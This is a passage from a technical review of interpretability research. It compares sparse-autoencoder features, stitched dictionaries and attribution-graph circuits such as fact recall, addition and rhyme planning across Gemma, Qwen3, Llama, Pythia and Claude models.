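3. Discard the pair if the correlation is below 0.1, if the two features' five strongest tokens have no word in common, or if those tokens include punctuation, spaces or line breaks.
4. Discard pairings in which several features have the same partner.

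The correlation between two features doesn't depend on their scale. Suppose a feature in one model has strengths (0, 0, 3, 0, 1, 0) on six tokens, and a feature in the other has strengths (0, 0, 6, 0, 2, 0). Their correlation is 1. If the second feature also fired at strength 6 on the second token, the correlation would fall to 0.60.

About 20% of pairs typically survived all four steps, with a range of 10% to 30%. This is a poor estimate of how many features two models share, because the word filters account for most of the discarded pairs. When Lan and colleagues compared the first-generation Gemma 2B with Gemma 2 2B at one pair of middle layers, these filters reduced 16,384 pairs to 4,214, and the one-to-one rule reduced those to 3,553. The four steps would exclude a comma feature that exists in both models but could keep a pair with a correlation of 0.15.

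The same procedure applied to Gemma 2 9B and its instruction-tuned version kept 22% of pairs on average across combinations of layers. The 20% kept between models of different sizes is therefore not much lower than the share kept between two versions of one model.

Lan and colleagues then asked whether the surviving features are arranged similarly in both models. They used SVCCA, which finds the linear transformations that make two sets of directions correlate as strongly as possible. For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same features at random. A second measure, which checks whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other, gave only 0.195. A linear map can therefore line up much of the arrangement, but only by stretching distances. Both scores describe only the pairs that passed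 the filters.

Lan and colleagues also compared a normal Pythia-70M with a copy that had random weights, and only 1% of pairs survived. But they had trained these dictionaries themselves on 100 million tokens, and with dictionaries like these, only 2% to 4% of pairs survived even when both models were normal. With the published Pythia dictionaries, trained on about 8 billion tokens, 20% to 30% survived. The quality of the dictionaries therefore affected the survival rate more than the random weights did.

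Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) provide a better baseline in *SharedSAE*. They trained a dictionary with 32,768 features for each of four open base models from different families: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. They then matched each feature to the most correlated feature in another model's dictionary, without any word filters. The median correlation was 0.45, compared with 0.77 between two Qwen3 dictionaries that differed only in their random seed. On a larger sample of text, 35% of features had a typical cross-model correlation above 0.5.

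The 0.77 comes from a single pair of dictionaries, so it is only a rough ceiling, but the gap between 0.45 and 0.77 suggests that the models differ by more than retraining alone would explain. These four models are similar in size but come from different developers. The extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 would allow the same comparison between small and large models in one family.

### Carrying a dictionary to a larger model

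If a linear map can line up two models' features, it could also move a whole dictionary from one model to the other. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this with a stitch, a linear map with an offset that turns one model's activations into another's. (Leask and colleagues used "stitching" in a different sense.)

For Gemma, Chen and colleagues connected layer 20 of the 2B model to layer 33 of the 9B model. On each token, the small model has an activation $x_s$ of 2,304 numbers and the large model has an activation $x_l$ of 3,584. They trained one map in each direction:

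$$T_\uparrow(x_s) = P_\uparrow x_s + b_\uparrow \qquad T_\downarrow(x_l) = P_\downarrow x_l + b_\downarrow$$

The training loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(T_\uparrow(x_s),\, x_l) + \text{MSE}(T_\downarrow(x_l),\, x_s) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(x_s)),\, x_s) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(x_l)),\, x_l)$$

The first two terms train each map to predict the other model's activation. The last two train the maps to undo each other, and Chen and colleagues gave them equal weight ($\alpha = 1$). The Gemma stitch needed at most 23 million tokens, while each Gemma Scope dictionary used at least 4 billion.

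With both maps, the small model's dictionary can process the large model's activations in three steps. First, translate the activation down. Second, compute the feature strengths with the original encoder:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(P_\downarrow x_l + b_\downarrow) + b_{enc}\big) = \sigma\big((W_{enc}P_\downarrow)\,x_l + (W_{enc}b_\downarrow + b_{enc})\big)$$

Third, decode and translate the result back up:

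$$\hat{x}_l = P_\uparrow(W_{dec}f + b_{dec}) + b_\uparrow = (P_\uparrow W_{dec})\,f + (P_\uparrow b_{dec} + b_\uparrow)$$

These equations have the same form as an ordinary sparse autoencoder, so the three steps collapse into a new dictionary for the large model:

$$W'_{enc} = W_{enc}P_\downarrow \qquad b'_{enc} = W_{enc}b_\downarrow + b_{enc}$$

$$W'_{dec} = P_\uparrow W_{dec} \qquad b'_{dec} = P_\uparrow b_{dec} + b_\uparrow$$

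The number of features and their thresholds stay the same. If feature 500 fires on idioms in the small model, anyone can check where feature 500 fires in the large one.

### How well the carried Gemma dictionary works

Chen and colleagues tested the carried dictionary without any further training:

| Measure | Original, on Gemma 2 2B | Carried, on Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of variance unexplained | 0.21 | 0.42 |
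| Added prediction loss | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Average active features (L0) | 77.2 | 74.7 |
| Dead features | 1.5% | 3.5% |

The transferred dictionary explains 58% of the variance in a model it wasn't trained on, but it does much worse than the original. The loss was greater for the smaller model pairs. Unexplained variance rose from 0.17 to 0.52 between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, and from 0.11 to 0.39 between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium.

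Chen and colleagues also tested the stitch without a dictionary. They ran text through the lower layers of the 2B model, used the stitch to translate the activations into the 9B model's activation space, and ran the 9B model's upper layers on the result. This combined model had a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.36 for the 9B model and 2.52 for the 2B model. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a choice among about 27 equally likely tokens, and 2.36 to a choice among about 11. The opposite combination, with the 9B model's lower layers and the 2B model's upper layers, had a lower loss of 2.73. The 9B model's upper layers seem to need information that the stitch cannot supply from the 2B model's activations.

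Two other measurements help explain the 0.85 of added loss in the table. Translating the 9B model's activations into the 2B model's space and back, without using a dictionary, raised the 9B model's loss by 0.30. Using the original dictionary on the 2B model raises that model's loss by 0.50. The sum is 0.80, close to the observed 0.85. Losses in different models need not add up this way, but the figures suggest that translation causes roughly a third of the added loss and the dictionary's ordinary errors cause most of the rest.

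### The rank limit

Some of the translation error is unavoidable, because a carried dictionary can respond to at most as many dimensions as the small model has. A toy example shows why. Suppose the small model has two dimensions, the large one has three, and the downward map keeps the first two:

$$P_\downarrow = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A feature with encoder row (0.6, 0.8) in the small model gets the row (0.6, 0.8, 0) in the large one. Its score is 5 on both the activations (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 9). If the large model uses the third dimension for a concept, no feature in the dictionary carried over from the small model can detect that concept, however many features the dictionary has.

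A trained stitch mixes dimensions instead of dropping some, but the encoder rows it carries over still span at most 2,304 of the 9B model's 3,584 dimensions, because every row of $W_{enc}P_\downarrow$ is a combination of the 2,304 rows of $P_\downarrow$. Activation changes orthogonal to these encoder rows, which cover at least 1,280 dimensions, leave every feature's strength unchanged. The decoder directions also span at most 2,304 dimensions, because they all lie in the column space of $P_\uparrow$.

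Further training on the large model removes the limit. On Pythia-160M, a dictionary initialized with features transferred from the small model needed 30% to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance than a randomly initialized one. Its features also rotated less during training, so the transferred features were already fairly close to ones that suit the larger model. This comparison assumes that the small model's dictionary already exists and the activations are already stored.

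### Which features and steering vectors carry over

To find out which kinds of feature transfer between models, Chen and colleagues classified features as structural or semantic. For each sample sentence, they had a language model write five others with the same grammar and punctuation but unrelated content, so a list of fruit might become a list of animals. They called a feature structural if it fired on all six sentences, as a feature for the last comma in a list would, and semantic if it fired on only some.

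The next test measured how well each feature's role carried over. For each token, it multiplied the feature's strength by how much the feature's direction directly favours the token that comes next, then correlated the results between the two models. In GPT-2, structural features carried over fairly consistently. Semantic features varied more, with many carrying over very well and many others hardly at all. The Pythia and Gemma pairs showed similar patterns.

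One interpretation is that larger models use their extra dimensions for more specific concepts. But Chen and colleagues point out that structural features fire more often and account for more of the variance, so training the stitch to minimise squared error favours them. The stitch could therefore fail to transfer a semantic feature that exists in both models.

Steering vectors show that this happens. For 20 European languages, Chen and colleagues subtracted a model's average activation on English text from its average on the same text in the other language. Adding the resulting direction should make the model reply in that language. They tested this on 163 prompts that didn't mention any language, using vectors computed directly on Gemma 2 9B and vectors carried up from the 2B model. These are the shares of replies in the target language for eight of them:

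| Language | 9B model's own vector | Vector carried from 2B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Danish | 65% | 14% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% |

Greek is the most informative case because both models have a direction that reliably produces Greek, but the stitch failed to connect them. The 2B model's own Greek vector worked on 85% of prompts in that model. Vectors for languages common in web text generally transferred better, probably because the stitch's training text contained little of the other languages. The stitch could fail to transfer rare concepts that matter for safety for the same reason.

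The French and Italian results are odd because the carried vectors did far better than the 9B model's own. Something evidently went wrong with those native vectors, so their performance is not a reliable upper limit for the carried ones. Chen and colleagues capped the ratio of carried to native performance at 1, which counts French and Italian as perfect transfers.

Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well, especially from the small model to the large one. Chen and colleagues computed them on the last token of a chat prompt, but the stitch had not been trained on the special tokens that mark chat turns. Some instructions also had only about ten examples. Flagships are chat models, so a stitch for one would need to be trained on chat data.

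Simple classifiers trained on Pythia-70M features generally did better than chance on Pythia-160M without retraining, but they did poorly at identifying programming languages and human languages. Retraining them on the same transferred features nearly closed the gap, so the features contained the necessary information even where the original classifiers failed.

Chen and colleagues also followed a few individual features whose functions were already known. One feature in GPT-2 small makes an attention head attend to the first token of the text, which effectively switches the head off. When they transferred it to GPT-2 medium, it had the same effect on one head and the opposite effect on another. So a feature that keeps its role may also gain a new one in the larger model.

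### One dictionary for several models

Ognev and colleagues avoid matching altogether by training a single dictionary, SharedSAE, on all four of their models together. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but the features have common numbers. Feature 8319, for example, fires on the word "free" in all four models, although its direction is different in each. Training works as follows:

1. *Align the text.* One tokenizer may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The procedure extends the shorter pieces until all four cover the same text, then takes each model's activation at the last token.
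2. *Compute strengths.* Each model $m$ has its own encoder, which produces a list $a_m$ of 32,768 strengths.
3. *Choose features jointly.* All four models use the same 128 features, those with the highest total after scaling each list to length 1:

$$I = \text{TopK}_{128}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\right)$$

4. *Reconstruct.* Each decoder rebuilds its own model's activation from its own strengths, and also from each other model's strengths after rescaling.

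Without the scaling in step 3, Gemma's much larger activations accounted for 93% of the total in one test. Half the time, one randomly chosen model selects the features instead, so the finished dictionary also works when only one model is running.

When features were selected separately for each model, SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average. Dictionaries trained separately for each model explained 83.1%, so the shared one kept 96.6% of their performance. The median correlation between a feature's strengths in two models was 0.785, compared with 0.43 for the best matches between separate dictionaries on the same text. On a typical token, 59 of the 128 features were selected independently in all four models.

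Ognev and colleagues also labeled 90 features separately for each of the four models, using that model's strongest examples and without seeing the other models' labels. For 88 of the features, all four labels named the same concept. The team had picked candidates that most models used and that fired at similar strengths, so this rate probably doesn't hold for the whole dictionary.

New models can join later. Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained only an encoder and decoder for the newcomer, using the features that the original models chose for each token. This table compares the variance explained with that of a dictionary trained only for the new model:

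| Model attached | Share of its own dictionary's performance |
|---|---|
| Each original model, left out in turn | 97.9% on average |
| Qwen3.5-2B, a partly different architecture | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 100.6% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B, from Tencent | 101.0% |

This would let a developer reuse public labels with little compute. Attaching each left-out model took less than an hour on one GPU, once the activations were available.

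### What training for agreement shows

SharedSAE shows that one set of firing patterns can describe four different models almost as compactly as four separate sets can. Forcing the models to use the same 128 features on each token reduced performance by 3.4%, and the loss should have been much larger if they organised text very differently.

But its agreement scores do not show that each model would have produced these features by itself. The training rewards a feature for firing at similar strengths across models, and an encoder can pick out any direction that tracks the desired pattern, whether or not the model uses that direction. Ognev and colleagues also tested an earlier version without the reward for rebuilding other models' activations. Its median correlation was 0.70 instead of 0.87, but its performance relative to separate dictionaries was almost the same (94.3% instead of 94.5%).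 Two sets of features can therefore rebuild the same activations about equally well but differ considerably in how closely they agree across models.

Attaching a new model to an existing dictionary gives better evidence of matching features, because the new model had no influence on the dictionary. However, its encoder was still trained to reproduce existing feature activations. Attaching a network with random weights would show how much of the success comes from giving all the models the same text.

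Agreement is weaker for the features' effects on output, which the training did not directly reward. Ognev and colleagues added each of 280 features to every model and listed the 30 tokens it promoted most. The median overlap between two models was 19%, compared with 0% for mismatched features. This figure understates the similarity, because a feature for rock layers promoted English words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. In a separate steering test on 12 features, the one for rock layers worked in all four models, while features that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, worked in none.

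SharedSAE is also badly suited to finding features unique to one model. Among the features that seemed specific to one model and barely correlated with the others, only 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in that model alone. This count is poor evidence that the models have few private features, because a feature that helps only one model takes up a dictionary slot that the other three could have used. Private features may be part of the variance that the shared dictionary fails to explain. An auditor could therefore attach a flagship to the dictionary successfully and still miss a dangerous feature found only in that flagship.

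### From a base model to its tuned version

A base model and its instruction-tuned version should be the easiest pair to match, since they have the same size, architecture and starting weights. Kissane and colleagues studied such pairs in 2024, and their paper's title states the conclusion: *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. Lan and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that features survive tuning, and their own results are consistent with it. When they compared the first-generation Gemma 2B with its tuned version, about half of the feature pairs passed their filters, and the two models' feature arrangements had an SVCCA similarity of 0.84.

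*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, by Chopra, is less reassuring. Chopra trained separate copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks: logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. Chopra then ran the same text through the model before and after training, and computed the features each time with one unchanged Gemma Scope 2 dictionary.

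The raw activations seemed to change very little, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 or higher in every task. The lists of feature strengths changed much more, especially in late layers. After 2,000 examples of logical inference, their similarity was 0.87 at layer 7 and 0.56 at layer 22. After refusal training, it was 0.71 at layer 22.

These figures are less contradictory than they look. For two activations of equal length, a cosine similarity of 0.96 means that their difference is 28% as long as either one. The encoder's threshold can turn a small change into a large one. If a feature has a threshold of 0.5 and tuning lowers its score from 0.52 to 0.49, its strength drops from 0.52 to zero. Low similarity at layer 22 therefore shows that the old dictionary gives different readings on the tuned model, which is a serious problem for monitoring, but the model may still have the underlying concepts.

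SharedSAE suggests that retraining the encoder and decoder can restore much of the fit. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct did as well with the frozen features as with its own dictionary, even though the original four models were all base models. A result from one tuned model is weak evidence, but it supports the extra training on chat data that McDougall and colleagues did for Gemma Scope 2.

### Predicting a larger model's answers

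A small model's features can also help researchers study a larger one without any matching. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether features of Gemma 2 2B could predict when the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B would answer a question correctly.

The 9B model answered factual questions, usually given with a supporting passage, and GPT-4o mini marked each answer right or wrong. The same questions were then run through the 2B model to record which of its 16,384 features were active. A simple classifier was trained to predict the 9B model's marks from those features.

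When the supporting text was correct, the classifiers scored above 80% on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. The 2B model's features did nearly as well as the 9B model's own, and sometimes better. Accuracy fell by about 20 points when the researchers removed the text or replaced it with misleading text.

Gallifant and colleagues present this as a step toward using small, interpretable models to oversee larger ones. But it is weak evidence that the two models share features, because the classifier may have learned only which questions are hard. A feature for obscure place names in the 2B model could predict wrong answers from the 9B model even if the 9B model had no such feature. Comparing the classifier with one that uses only the words of the question would show how much the features add.

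### The distance to a flagship

The largest model in any of these experiments has 9 billion parameters. Ognev and colleagues tested models with 1 to 2 billion, mostly on English text and at one depth in each model. A flagship could be hundreds of times larger than the 9B model, and the results show no clear trend to extrapolate. Lan and colleagues also gave the 2B and 9B models dictionaries of the same width, 16,384 features, which left little room for any additional concepts in the larger model.

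The rank limit tightens as the size gap grows. A dictionary carried from Gemma 2 2B can respond to at most 64% of the 9B model's dimensions. One carried from Gemma 3 1B to Gemma 3 27B could respond to at most 1,152 of 5,376 dimensions, or 21%. Outsiders could test how much this matters, because both models and their dictionaries are public.

Outsiders could not match a small model's features to Gemini's by pairing features, training a stitch or attaching Gemini to SharedSAE, because all three methods require Gemini's activations. They could repeat Gallifant and colleagues' experiment on Gemini, since it needs only Gemini's answers, but a good score would not show which features Gemini has.

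## Do circuits found in one model appear in others?

Two models can have the same features but connect them differently. Researchers study these connections with attribution graphs, which map how features influence other features and the output on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method at Anthropic on an 18-layer language model, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Other researchers have since looked for the Claude circuits in open models. They have found simple ones, such as the circuit for recalling a fact in two steps, but have had much less success finding the one for planning a rhyme.

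### Building an attribution graph

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues traced how it does so with a method that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) also describe in *circuit-tracer*, their paper on the Circuit Tracer library. It has six steps:

1. *Replace the MLPs.* Transcoders take over the work of the MLPs. Their output is never exactly right, so researchers add back the missing part at each layer and token as an "error node".
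2. *Hold attention fixed.* Researchers copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws from earlier ones, from the model's original run. They do the same for the scaling factors in the normalisation layers.
3. *Compute direct effects.* With those quantities fixed, the score of a feature $j$ is a plain sum of contributions $c$ from everything before it:

$$\text{score}_j = \sum_{\text{features } i} c_{ij} + \sum_{\text{tokens } t} c_{tj} + \sum_{\text{errors } e} c_{ej} + \text{bias}_j$$

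4. *Prune.* The full graph is too dense to read, so the software removes the features and connections that have little influence on the output. One example in the library's paper keeps 80% of the influence among nodes and 95% among connections.
5. *Group and label.* People label the remaining features and merge those that seem to do the same job.
6. *Intervene.* Researchers suppress or add groups of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

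Suppose a "say Austin" feature has a score of 5, with no contribution from bias (the numbers are invented). "Texas" features contribute 2.2, "say a capital" features 1.4, the word "Dallas" 0.4 directly, and error nodes 1. The graph then shows a two-step path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a weak direct path from Dallas. The fifth of the score that comes from error nodes can't be interpreted.

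The real graph for Claude also contained both a two-step route and a shortcut. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

### What the graph leaves out

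Error nodes can carry so much of the influence on a model's output that they hide the important steps. Researchers measure this with a replacement score, the share of that influence they can trace through features back to the input tokens. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a 2025 report by researchers from five organisations, Hanna and colleagues describe a set of GPT-2 transcoders that scored 0.723. Further training brought the replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's, but the score fell slightly, to 0.705. A replacement model can therefore imitate the original model's output better while explaining less of how the original produces it.

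The graph also takes attention as given, so it can't show why a token attended to one word and not another. For example, in a circuit that Lindsey and colleagues found for naming the opposite of "small" in French, the graph omits a crucial link between the "antonym" and "large" features, which seems to work by changing what attention heads attend to. The OpenMOSS team has extended the method with nodes for attention, and Neuronpedia can now draw such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

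Each graph covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model computed 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published circuits from those successes. If a researcher can't find one of these circuits in another model, the circuit may still be there, because the method often fails.

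Interventions are a partial remedy. Lindsey and colleagues held earlier layers at their altered values, so some of the effects on features were bound to agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

The type of transcoder changes the graph too. McDougall and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders produce smaller graphs than single-layer ones, but their published comparison covers only one prompt, "The National Data Authority (N", on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B. They ranked the features in each graph by influence and counted how many it took to reach a given share of the total influence. Skip connections reduced that number for both types of transcoder. Hanna and colleagues also found that cross-layer transcoders did better on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even with the same number of parameters, though single-layer ones were "not dramatically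 worse".

The two groups reached different conclusions about skip connections, but both could be right because they used different measures. Hanna and colleagues found that on GPT-2, skip connections reduced reconstruction error but generally lowered the replacement score (how much of a graph is traceable), possibly because they pass errors from earlier layers forward. McDougall and colleagues measured how compact a graph is.

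The public cross-layer transcoders cover only small models, so a comparison of Claude with a large open model uses a cross-layer transcoder for Claude and another type for the open model. The comparison has to be between broad steps that people define by hand, such as "Texas" leading to "Austin".

### Recall and addition

According to Hanna and colleagues, replications on small open models have reproduced many of the Claude findings, though the behaviours involved are often less "exciting". Two-step recall is the clearest case. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, describes three tests of the Dallas circuit in Gemma 2 2B:

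| Intervention | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress "capital" | Texas |
| Suppress "Texas" | Albany, the capital of New York |
| Add a "California" feature | Sacramento |

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by tracing ordinary MLP neurons, without a dictionary. Small groups of neurons handled specific steps, such as going from a city to its state, and steering those groups changed the answer. In a separate grammar test on the base version of the model, about 200 neurons almost fully accounted for its choice between singular and plural verbs.

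Neuron circuits are useful for comparing models because neurons are part of the model itself, so differences between two neuron circuits cannot come from differences in dictionary training. However, superposition makes individual neurons hard to label.

The recall circuit appears in models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, which is good evidence for a shared circuit at a coarse level. The circuit's shape depends partly on the question, since any model that works out the state first will represent Texas as a step between Dallas and Austin. The models could still differ in how much they rely on the shortcut, which none of these comparisons measures.

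Older work that traces whole attention heads suggests the same. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) examines how models complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Individual heads gained or lost their roles during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same and tended to be similar in models of very different sizes.

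A model's size can affect how many of its features it uses in more than one language. Lindsey and colleagues ran paragraphs and their translations through Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model, and measured how many features were active in both languages. The overlap was greater in Haiku, especially between English and Chinese. Someone who studied only the smaller model would underestimate how much of Haiku's processing is shared across languages.

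Addition shows how two matching graphs could mislead. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other determines that the sum ends in 5, using a feature that works like an entry in an addition table and fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95. The same feature fires in academic citations, where adding a journal's volume number to the year before its founding gives the year of publication. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

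Hanna and colleagues note that other researchers, using different methods, have found evidence that transformers arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs don't seem to recover this structure, perhaps because transcoders are trained to preserve information but not geometry. A transcoder may split one smooth curve into many separate table entries. If so, two models could both appear to use an addition table because researchers examined both with transcoders.

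One way to check a circuit-tracing tool is to try it on a circuit that researchers have already mapped by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* does this with GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing a number greater than a given one. McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem whether Gemma 3 4B uses the same algorithm for addition as Claude.

### Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

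A model can write a rhyming line by improvising, choosing the rhyme only when it reaches the end, or by picking the last word first and writing toward it. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation.

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the attribution graph for "rabbit", important features were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and these candidate-word features later promoted the final word.

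Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the features for both candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and added a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. They tried this at each token, and it affected the final word only at the line break. The planned word also shaped the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped to produce "like", which sets up the comparison, and when they were suppressed, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead.

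The broadest test used a random sample of 25 poems. With "rabbit" or "green" added at the planning site, Claude ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. For example, a line about shelves of books became "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green." One example presented as a success ends in "hare" rather than "rabbit", so the count may include close synonyms.

The 70% measures how often Claude can write toward a word that someone else has supplied, not how often it plans poems by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. Either their dictionary lacked features for the other planned words, or Claude doesn't always plan.

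### Planning in Qwen3

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They set two conditions, forward planning and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write the words that lead up to it. A model that internally represents "Austin" while writing "The capital of Texas is" meets only the first condition, because it would have written "is" without that representation.

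The simplest test requires the model to plan one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", but only because "accountant" comes next. All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct. Only the 14B model also got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a", and the 4B and 8B models fell in between. In a similar test with "is" and "are", models below 14B could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", which suggests that the smaller models' trouble is using the answer early enough.

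In the 14B model's attribution graphs, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed into features that promote "an". To test their role, Hanna and Ameisen set such features to zero on examples the models got right and multiplied them by five on examples the models got wrong. Zeroing them made "an" less likely and multiplying them made it much more likely, while the "a" cases hardly changed. Multiplying random features did not help.

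The intervention also worked on the 4B and 8B models, so they have at least part of the mechanism. When these models failed on an "an" example, far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded. The 14B model had many active in both cases, and the two smallest models seldom had any. Someone who looked for this circuit only in Qwen3-1.7B would have missed it, even though it exists in larger Qwen3 models.

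Hanna and Ameisen also ruled out the simpler explanation that the direction for "accountant" happens to favour "an" directly. When they boosted the planning features while freezing all the others, most of the effect disappeared. The effect therefore depends mostly on intermediate features, which is closer to a real chain of steps.

Hanna and Ameisen tested planning in rhyming couplets by giving the models 985 first lines written by Qwen3-32B. The 14B model completed about 60% with a true rhyme, or about 80% counting matching vowels. But its circuit differed from Claude's. The model began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending made it attend back to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyming sound were active. The rhyming features then became active in the second line and promoted a word with the right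 sound.

Next, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planned rhyme sound by reversing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosting those of another couplet. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which counts as forward planning. To look for backward planning, they took the second lines written with and without this steering, cut off the last word, and had the models finish both while steering them toward the new rhyme. The models produced it about equally often in both cases, so the words written under steering led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

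Hanna and Ameisen found some signs of planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of the 14B model's couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" was active shortly before the phrase "in the night". Boosting features like this in ordinary stories made the larger models more often write a whole phrase that fitted the word. Even so, Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare in Qwen3-14B.

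### Smaller models and the line break

Jacopin ran the line-break experiment on even smaller models in *Planning or Improvisation?*. The study covers four base models (Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B) with six open cross-layer transcoders in seven combinations. Jacopin splits the Claude result into three claims: steering works at only one position, that position is the line break, and features for the planned word are active there.

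Only the first claim held up. In all seven combinations, steering had an effect at a single position, but that position was the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word. Random features also had their largest effect there, because a direction added at the last token immediately affects the next word. The real rhyme features differed from random ones in the size of their effect. They raised the probability of the injected word to 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama, while no random feature raised the probability of the word it promoted most above 0.003. In the five Qwen3 combinations, the probability of the injected word never exceeded 0.01, which was too low to change the text.

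At the line break, the same steering had no effect on the rhyme. Jacopin also checked whether the direction of each feature active there favoured the upcoming rhyme. Such features were no more common at line breaks than in the middle of a line. In Gemma, they made up 0.00% of active features at line breaks and 0.28% at the comparison tokens.

These prompts left only the last word to write, so the models had little to plan. Jacopin therefore ran a second test in which the prompt stopped at the line break and the model wrote the whole next line. The injected word often came out immediately:

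| Model and dictionary | Lines per condition | Steered lines that began with the injected word | Lines ending in the injected rhyme, unsteered | The same, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | 720 | 703 | 21 | 38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million features | 720 | 366 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 524,000 features | 540 | 470 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, about 16,000 features per layer | 180 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

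A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out," starts with the injected word, "around", and ends in the rhyme the poem already required. The rise from 21 to 38 is misleading because some lines both started and ended with the injected word. If we count only lines without that word, the number falls from 17 to 0.

This test could have detected redirection rates as low as about 2% in Llama and the wider Gemma dictionary, 5% in Qwen3, and 6% in the narrower Gemma dictionary. An effect like Claude's 70% would have been obvious. The Qwen3 result is weaker evidence because steering barely changed even the first word.

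### Patching the line break without a transcoder

All these tests depend on having the right features, but Jacopin's last experiment does not. Jacopin took two poems that are identical until the last word of the third line, which sets a different rhyme in each. He replaced the activation at the line break in one poem with the activation from the other, at every layer, and let Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line.

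If Gemma stored a plan for the rhyme at the line break, replacing the activations there with those from another poem should make the new line tend to follow that poem's rhyme. This happened in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4%. The activations at the two line breaks differed, so they contained some information about the preceding word, but this information had no detectable effect on Gemma's choice of rhyme.

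In this experiment, the original third line was still in the prompt, so Gemma could attend to that line's last word and rhyme with it. A model that rhymes the way Qwen3-14B does would produce this result. The test therefore shows that the line break does not control the rhyme, but it does not rule out a plan stored elsewhere. It also covers only one model, because Llama rarely rhymed on poems of this form.

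Another method that doesn't need a transcoder is steering with the average difference between two sets of activations. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) proposes simple techniques of this kind for testing planning in rhymes and question answering. Jacopin repeated the rhyming procedure on three models. Steering cut the share of lines that rhymed from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B, but similar steering raised the share by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B. The steering vector was also 29 times as long in Gemma as in Llama 3.2 1B, so the same strength setting changes the activations by different amounts in different models. These results show that such vectors affect rhyming, but not that a model has chosen a particular word in advance.

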